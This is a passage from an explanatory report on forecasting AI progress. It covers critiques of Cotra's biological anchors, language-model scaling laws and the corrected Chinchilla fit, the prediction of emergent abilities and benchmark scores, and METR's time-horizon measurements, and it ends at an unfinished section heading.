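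Cotra's model does let the requirement fall at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky expected changes that no steady rate would capture. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares these changes to the invention of the aeroplane, since nobody could build one in 1900 and many people could in 1920. Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would produce machine intelligence only in the 2050s, people had thirty years to find better ones, so the true date was probably earlier.

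Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered that the anchors give bounds. *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, refers sceptical readers to an essay whose title makes this point. The bounding argument depends on few of the details in Cotra's report. He writes that models of roughly the brain's size should arrive within a decade or so, and that if the trends hold, even the most extreme requirements in the report will probably become affordable this century. A better algorithm than the brain's would only make the date earlier.

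*Fermi estimate of future training runs* makes the same kind of bounding argument. It multiplies budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion by 10¹⁹ to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, which gives training runs of 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP over the next 20 to 50 years. It also estimates that 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters would be enough to match the brain on anything a person can do in one second. These ranges make it hard to argue that human abilities are clearly out of reach, even without algorithmic progress.

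Karnofsky's reply answers the objection that AI will use a different algorithm, since an algorithm that needs less computation cannot break an upper bound. But the bound is less certain than it looks. Cotra's evolution anchor counts only nervous systems, and rerunning evolution would also require simulating the bodies and surroundings that decided which animals survived. The claim that the computation will become affordable depends on price falls that may stop. An upper bound also doesn't rule out early dates, which were the ones Yudkowsky cared about. "Probably this century" is compatible with both 2030 and 2090, so nothing that happened between 2020 and 2026 could have tested it. Cotra's report did publish a median, however, and people remember medians.

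### Cotra's inputs after six years

Some of the inputs can be tested. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) put Epoch AI's measurements into a successor to Cotra's model, which her colleague Tom Davidson had published in 2023, and Alexander carried the comparison back to the original:

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive run in 2025 | $1 billion | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
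| Yearly growth in spending on a run | 1.4 times, after 2025 | 2.5 times |
| Yearly growth in computing per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.35 to 1.6 times |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.3 times | About 3 times |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Longer over time |
| Yearly growth, all combined | 2.5 times | 10.7 to 12 times |

Alexander gives the expected growth as 3.6 times, but he uses the same number for the measured growth in computing alone. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to 2.5, which is also the figure Crox uses for Davidson's model.

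She forecast spending very well. The largest training runs of 2020 cost a few million dollars, and her forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was within a factor of three of the actual figure. Most people did not expect such a boom. She expected it to slow after that, but companies' total spending figures suggest that it hasn't yet. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

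Cotra's main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She relied mostly on one study, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She lengthened that to two or three years, reasoning that researchers can improve a narrow benchmark faster than the general abilities she cared about. She also wrote that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her adjustment made the error worse, but the study's figure was the larger problem. It amounts to a gain of 1.7 times a year, so using it unchanged would have closed less than a third of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. Even a threefold yearly gain may be low for recent models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) argues for 16 to 60 times a year, at least for models catching up with abilities that other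 models already have.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress moves the date a long way. If GPT-4.5 counts as 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2020 standards and that figure grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, it reaches the medium-horizon anchor in early 2031 instead of 2044. The run would cost around $150 billion, still under Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had spotted early that Cotra entered the algorithmic rate as a single number, with no range around it. This weakness meant the model could not show how much the date depended on the rate, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as 2030.

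### Whether the corrected date vindicates the method

Alexander finds this history encouraging because changing one or two parameters makes a forecast from 2020 agree with what well-informed people in 2026 expect. He reports that Crox got a date of 2030 by putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model.

In Crox's account, faster growth alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to 2030, Crox also cut the computing required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. The lower figure came from a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, combined with Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase. Crox admits that the guess is hard to ground in data, but it concerns machines people can test, and it replaced the brain-based anchors as the basis for the computing requirement.

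Alexander's check on the horizons is also shaky. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that a horizon of seconds is ruled out because AI systems already complete tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon is the time it takes during training to find out whether a change helped, not the length of the tasks a finished model can do. Language models learned mostly by predicting the next word, with almost immediate feedback, and went on to do work that takes hours. If anything, that favours short horizons, as Cotra came to think in 2022.

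David Schneider-Joseph raised a more fundamental objection in a comment that Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. To convert the brain's computing into a machine's, Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Her evidence included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have come out much the same in 2000 or 2040, so they cannot show how good the algorithms of 2020 were. The model depends on an estimate specific to 2020 because it counts algorithmic progress from that year. If Cotra had written the report in 2000 and used the same factor of 300, the computing requirement would have started at the same level but begun falling twenty years earlier.

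*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that the method failed, whatever date it gave. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel, and the product of five such guesses is typically off by less than a factor of five. It doesn't work when nobody knows whether a quantity is relevant, and averaging several such quantities only hides the problem. The paper's example is the evolution anchor, most of which is the computing done by nematode worms. Alexander anticipates this objection and replies that the extreme anchors cancel out and that dropping them barely changes the result. His arithmetic is right, but the median gains no support from two doubtful numbers on opposite sides of it.

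Yudkowsky did better on direction, since he expected AI sooner than 2050 and informed opinion has moved towards his view. But he gave no date, and direction is easier to get right. The new paradigm he expected has only partly appeared. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* points out that GPT-5 used about 2.5 times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. It adds that much of the recent progress came from letting models reason for longer before they answer, which Cotra's model does not account for. A commenter objected that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can only briefly replace growth in training.

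All these verdicts compare one forecast with other forecasts. The anchors can be properly tested only when a transformative model exists and someone can say how much computation its training would have taken with 2020 methods. A figure near 10³² FLOP would favour the short-horizon network, and one near 3 × 10³⁴ would strongly support Cotra's central guess. If the figure is 10³⁰, the model will have arrived early because training needed far less computation than expected for a brain-sized network, and correcting the growth rates would not have fixed the forecast.

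## Language models: predicting error from training compute

Language model developers have a more direct way than Cotra's anchors to estimate what more training compute will achieve. They train a series of small models, measure each one's average error in predicting text, and extrapolate the trend to a large model that they can afford to train only once. This method predicts only the large model's average error, which is much less than Cotra tried to forecast, but developers can check the prediction as soon as the model is trained.

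### What training changes

A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The network reads some text and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. The program takes the probability of the token that actually came next and calculates its negative natural logarithm. The average over many tokens is the loss.
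3. For every parameter, the program calculates how the loss would change if the parameter were slightly higher.
4. It moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If the network reads the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 10%, that token contributes 2.3 to the average loss. At 50%, it contributes 0.7. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla went through these steps more than 600,000 times, with 1.5 to 3 million tokens each time.

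An untrained copy of Chinchilla is a useful control. It has the same 70 billion parameters and takes the same computation to run, about 140 billion operations per token, but its parameters are random. It therefore gives each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of roughly 1 in 32,000. Its loss is about ln 32,000, or 10.4. The trained model's loss is about 2.0, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 7.

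The two networks are the same size and take the same amount of compute to run, so the difference between them comes from training, which CerebroSim never had.

Prediction is also equivalent to compression, because a program can store likely tokens in fewer bits (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Storing text with the untrained network would take about 15 bits per token, and with the trained one fewer than three.

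### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, showed that a language model's loss falls along a power law as the model grows, so each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by the same fraction. They recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

Developers mostly followed this advice, so models grew much faster than their training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

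Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice by training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that model size and data should grow equally, so a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text. They attributed part of their disagreement with the 2020 team to the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters and is gradually lowered during training. The 2020 team used the same schedule for every model and measured some losses partway through training, before the learning rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their length.

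Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

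Their constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

| | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published fit worse. The old constants imply that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The corrected constants agree with Chinchilla and with two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

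### A worked prediction

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected constants give:

size term: 482.01 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 = 0.0815

data term: 2,085.43 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 0.0752

loss: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

The same calculation for Gopher, which used about as much compute, gives 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 2.000. Gopher's larger network reduces the size term, but its shortage of text raises the text term by more. Adding 1% more text would have lowered Gopher's loss nearly three times as much as adding 1% more parameters. For Chinchilla the two effects were almost equal, which indicates that its compute was divided well between parameters and text.

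DeepMind built Chinchilla to test this advice, and it predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla was also trained with a better method for updating its parameters. It was also trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test material.

The formula predicts that reducing the loss further will take far more compute. A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would need a hundred times the compute to reach a predicted loss of 1.886. That would remove more than half of the loss above the floor, E, but only 4% of the total.

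It also shows that such fits are fragile. For Chinchilla, the unrounded original constants give a loss of 1.921, fairly close to the corrected 1.974. For the model with a hundred times the compute, they give 1.806, which is impossible under the corrected fit because its floor is 1.817. The floor is uncertain by about 0.03, but two fits to mostly the same runs should not differ in this way.

Other tests support using the formula to divide compute between parameters and text more than they support its long-range predictions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of text to parameters stays nearly constant because a and b are nearly equal, and it found that this guidance still holds after reanalysis. But when *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to runs that used less compute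 and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much, the predictions were poor and got worse as the gap grew. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, also found that choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions significantly.

### Forecasting GPT-4's loss

OpenAI successfully extrapolated much further, predicting GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). Training the largest of these models took at most about 2 × 10²¹ operations, based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

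The team fitted a simpler curve, L = aCᵇ + c, where C is the training compute, b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. They measured loss on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. The team made its prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI probably managed this because it had designed its training methods to behave predictably at different sizes. Each small model was trained with a scaled-down version of the same procedure, so the curve only had to predict the error that procedure would produce at a larger scale. The Chinchilla formula, by contrast, has to cover every combination of model size and data, including badly balanced ones.

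This is only one published success, and a company has less reason to publicise a forecast that missed. OpenAI did not disclose the fitted constants, the model's size or its training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

### Architecture and scale

A scaling law applies to one method of building and training a network, and a different architecture may have a different curve. For example, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) examines models that fill in hidden words across a passage instead of predicting the next one. As compute increases, their optimal size and amount of training text grow at about the same rates as for standard models. But for any given amount of compute, the optimum is 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Chinchilla's rule recommends, with a correspondingly smaller network.

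Researchers measure an architecture's advantage by how much less compute it needs to reach the same loss, and that advantage can depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The transformer's advantage was substantially larger at higher compute. The gain from switching from the 2020 advice on compute budgets to Chinchilla's was also substantially larger at higher compute.

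The formula shows how this happens with the budget advice. Suppose two developers both start with a model of 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. As their budgets grow, one follows the 2020 advice and the other increases size and text equally. The corrected constants give the following advantage for equal growth:

| Increase in compute | How many times less compute equal growth needs for the same loss |
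|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 times | 25 |

The last row extrapolates far beyond the fitted runs, so its exact figure is unreliable. But the same idea is useless at the smallest scale and very useful at the largest, which an experiment at a single scale would not show.

Such effects can be hard to measure. One example is the advantage of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines this advantage growing from 1.1 times in small runs to 4 times in large ones. In the early 2022 measurements that Hoffmann and colleagues cite, the benefit instead shrank as models grew, but those experiments trained every model on the same amount of text, which may have hidden some of the improvement.

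### What this means for measured algorithmic progress

Forecasters such as Cotra usually treat algorithmic progress as a steady multiplier on compute that is the same for training runs of every size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) supported this simplification by finding that changes in the scaling exponents seemed to contribute almost nothing to past progress.

Later work casts doubt on the idea that algorithmic progress helps models of every size equally. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes improvements that shift the whole line relating compute to ability, which help equally at every scale, from those that make the line steeper, which help large runs most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that developers at the frontier have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those building small models have gained far less.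 The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which models a researcher compares.

This also means forecasters cannot safely treat compute and algorithms as independent trends. If the best ideas improve results only in large training runs, slower growth in the supply of chips or electricity would slow algorithmic progress too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which better algorithms stop helping once there isn't enough compute to exploit them. Cotra's forecast could then underestimate progress while compute is growing quickly and overestimate it after that growth stops.

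"Algorithmic progress" also includes better training data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each combination of public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on question-answering tests because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different text. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods had made it 3.7 times more efficient.

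Multiplied together, these give a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9 times a year. That is well below the threefold rate Epoch AI measured, as one would expect if small runs miss some of the gains. Patel and Han make a similar point about the 3.7: many improvements to models prevent training from breaking down on large clusters, and a small experiment doesn't measure that benefit. They also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models more than large ones, so the relative contributions of data and methods could differ at the frontier.

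### When text runs short

The formula also shows why developers cannot rely on compute alone. If DeepMind had trained an infinitely large network on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term would have vanished but the data term would have stayed at 0.075. The predicted loss would have been 1.892, slightly worse than that of the model with ten times the parameters and text.

Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens of training text. Patel and Han point out that the internet isn't growing fast enough to supply such amounts indefinitely, and that filtering a fixed collection can improve it only to a limited extent. Developers who keep only the best text have to repeat it dozens of times, which works less well than training on a larger collection of more ordinary text. Text written by AI models may help, but Patel and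 Han did not test whether it can expand a collection without making the trained model worse.

Developers also use more text than Chinchilla's ratio recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio minimises loss for a given training budget, but companies also pay to run the finished model. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. According to Patel and Han, frontier models may use up to 100 times more text per parameter than recommended, which makes the shortage more pressing.

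The best ratio of tokens to parameters may also depend on the source of the text, but the evidence is mixed. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, at Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply an ideal size of 40 billion parameters on one collection of web text and 73 billion on another. The lower figure came from the faulty fit. The corrected constants give about 72 billion, so most of the apparent difference disappears. However, Besiroglu and colleagues cite other work in which higher-quality text reduced the best number of tokens per parameter.

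### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

The loss curves cover only pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text. The reinforcement learning that follows maximizes a reward, often the share of problems the model solves, so forecasting it requires a different curve.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) proposes an S-shaped one:

R(C) = S + (T − S) / (1 + (M/C)ᵏ)

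R is the share of problems solved, S is the share solved before reinforcement learning, and T is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model solves 20% of problems at the start, its ceiling is 60%, M is 1,000 hours of processor time and k is 1. It solves 40% after 1,000 hours, 50% after 3,000, 56% after 9,000 and nearly 59% after 27,000. A simpler law, which several teams use, adds a fixed number of percentage points each time compute grows by a fixed factor. Someone who fitted it to the results at 1,000 and 3,000 hours would predict 60% at 9,000 and 70% at 27,000. The two laws can therefore agree closely on early results and still give very different forecasts.

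*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that curves fitted to the early part of training closely matched the final results. It also reports that a method that outperforms another with little compute can fall behind it with more, which fits Sutton's argument for methods that make good use of computation. A developer who compared methods only by their results in small runs, without extrapolating the curves, could therefore pick the wrong one.

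*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested both laws. The laws fitted the existing results almost perfectly, but their forecasts in mathematics were highly reliable only up to about twice the compute, and their forecasts in coding and planning varied more. By comparison, the GPT-4 forecast spanned a factor of 10,000. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and training settings also follow power laws in compute, but noted that few such studies exist. Research on reinforcement learning scaling is roughly where pretraining research was in 2020, when the first laws fitted well but were a poor guide to model size.

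### A loss curve drawn against the calendar

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that produced major results in mathematics. These losses are lower than Chinchilla's partly because code is more predictable than ordinary writing.

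Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier trend would have underestimated the next year's progress by a factor of about seven.

OpenAI's chart has dates on the horizontal axis, so this does not show that scaling laws failed. A scaling law predicts the result of a training run, but not when a company will be able to carry it out. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and extra compute at once. If so, loss could have followed compute and methods quite regularly even though its trend over time changed abruptly.

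The way loss was measured may explain part of the pattern. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the larger vocabulary it introduced with GPT-4o. Larger vocabularies have longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so an uncorrected loss would hide some of the progress after GPT-4. The test set was also small.

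*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) emphasises that the chart also leaves out reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from this later training and from models that reason before answering.

### What the brain simulations lacked

Loss is most predictable when developers keep the method fixed, use the same source of data, measure the quantity that training improves, and train a series of small models first. Each brain simulation lacked at least one of these conditions:

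| Model | Conditions it met | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's cortex models | A series of sizes | A fixed method, data to learn from, an objective |
| Blue Brain's rat cortex | A fixed method, a series of sizes | Data to learn from, an objective |
| Spaun | An error to minimise for each connection, scores on tasks | Training data for most of its parts, a series of sizes |
| Whole fly brain | A fixed method, one connectome, scores against experiments | Training, a series of sizes |
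| Fly visual system | A fixed method, film clips to learn from, an objective | A series of sizes |
| Fudan's Digital Brain | A fixed method, a brain scan to match, a series of sizes | An objective beyond matching the scan, enough data to set individual synapses |
| CerebroSim | A fixed method | Data to learn from, an objective |

IBM's team could extrapolate memory and computing speed because it measured them, but it had no such measure of how well the cortex worked.

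The fly vision model learned most like a language model, but its connectome fixed the number of neurons. More training could reduce the error only to that network's limit, and the researchers could not make the network ten times larger to lower that limit.

Training adjusts more parameters in a larger language model, whereas Fudan's team fitted the same number of distributions however many neurons the program drew from them.

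## Language models: predicting abilities from error and compute

Developers can forecast a language model's loss from its training compute fairly well, but people who use or regulate the model want to know which tasks it will be able to do. Forecasting this takes a second step, from loss to ability, which is much less reliable. Reinforcement learning makes that step harder, because it can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss.

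### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. Some of their examples:

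| Task | Training compute at which the ability appeared (FLOP) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10²² | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| Answering questions truthfully | 5 × 10²³ | Gopher, 280 billion |
| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM, 540 billion |

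GPT-3 and Chinchilla both failed the task in the last row. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested training a different kind of network. PaLM then succeeded without such a change, using five to eight times as much compute as the earlier models.

The jumps may look sharper than they were, because developers train only a few sizes of each model. The two GPT-3 models in the table differ 13-fold in compute, and PaLM's two largest versions differ about tenfold. A score could have climbed steadily between those sizes without anyone seeing it.

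The thresholds also depend on how people use the model. Wei and colleagues report that a model with 40 million parameters began to benefit from writing out its working on eight-digit sums, after some training on the method. That model had used about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3,500 times less than the GPT-3 model that managed four or five digits without written working. The comparison is loose because GPT-3 had no special training in arithmetic, but it shows that the compute a task requires is not fixed.

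### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness might be a mirage. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, they argued that scores such as exact match, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer, can jump while the probability a model assigns to the right answer improves smoothly.

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and its errors at different steps are independent. If it gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per step:

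| Compute | Correct at each step | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 80% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 97.5% | 78% |

Someone who tested the two smallest models on 100 tasks would probably see no successes from the first and at most one or two from the second. They might conclude that scale does not help, and then be surprised by the next two models. If they had scored individual steps instead, they would have seen the error rate fall from 80% to 40% and could have forecast the later results. For example, completing half the tasks requires 93.3% accuracy per step, which in this model takes about 3,800 times the starting compute.

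Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six of their tasks, they found that small models gave the correct answers steadily higher probabilities while their scores stayed near chance. They still thought the explanation incomplete, because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, where a model picks one answer and has no intermediate steps to get wrong.

Later work supports both sides. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that smoother measures remove some jumps but not all. For example, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the scores can form two separate clusters. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. This threshold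 exists under any scoring rule, but it concerns network depth on an artificial task, and a developer could add layers without using more total compute.

Schaeffer's argument helps forecasters only if they know which smooth quantity to measure and how it relates to success. In the ten-step example, they would need to know the number of steps and whether errors are independent. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes would have a success rate above p¹⁰. The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters, since a program with one wrong line in ten may not run.

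### How well benchmark scores follow the curve

In the simplest kind of forecast, researchers train several small models, plot their benchmark scores against their losses, and extend the line. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check how often this could work. Only 18 tasks (39%) had scores that changed in proportion to a simple transformation of the loss. Among the rest, some scores fell as models grew, some rose and then fell, some were too noisy to show a trend, and some stayed flat and then rose sharply.

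The choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a result. On a set of questions about conversations, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but more slowly when they measured it on computer code. Small differences in testing also mattered. On a test of common sense, scores went up and down as scale increased in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

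The 39% figure reflects common practice and may understate what careful forecasters could do. A score that stays flat and then rises along an S-shaped curve counts as irregular here, although someone with enough models on the rising part could extrapolate it. Poor training can also hide regularities. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many different settings, such as learning rates, and used them to predict the loss of a 268-million-parameter model. With 4 settings per size they could see no scaling law, with 64 they saw a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. They also rely on earlier work which found that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, but they warn that small errors compound in extrapolation.

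Forecasters can use published scores from many developers' models instead of training their own series. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that conventional fits often use three to five models from one family. The paper instead summarises each model's benchmark scores as a few underlying abilities, and assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. Combining families gives many more data points, but the forecast fails if a new family gains abilities in different proportions.

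*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) shows how much such methods depend on precedent. Its program predicted scores on BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, from the scores of other models and tasks. Predictions were good when the program's data included a closely related task, or a related model's score on the same task. Its errors included overestimates and predictions of sudden gains that never happened. Such a program is useful for filling gaps in a table of results, but forecasters usually care most about models and tasks that have no close precedent.

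*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) addresses the easier question of how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after all later training. An S-shaped curve gave a calibration error of 2.2% on models outside the fitted data, compared with 3.6% for a baseline that ignored compute, so knowing the compute removed about two-fifths of the error. The curve describes what good later training can achieve, so a particular model may fall well below it.

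### METR's time horizon

Once the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark, its score cannot show further progress, and different benchmarks have no common unit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

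METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as only 25 minutes. These figures imply a k of about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. It predicts 99% success for tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more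 tasks, and very short ones.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in two hours. The people METR times are new to the task, like freelance contractors, and most of the tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead.

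The original results showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon by up to 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The estimates were highly uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5's was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from under 3 hours to over 12, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. In April 2026, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. By May, METR was marking any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

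METR therefore added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours. The best models of March 2025 had reached about one hour. Growth from one hour to 27 over that period would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

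The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A consistent error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress. The growth rate would also be wrong if METR happened to time more skilled people on the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

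Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This helps explain the rapid growth between GPT-4, at under 4 minutes, and the one-hour models of early 2025. It cannot explain the even faster growth since then, because those models were already past the easier range.

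The models did worse on the new tests that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers found none of the AI evaluations designed by the models useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so its gains may not carry over to these tasks.

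### If computing power grows more slowly

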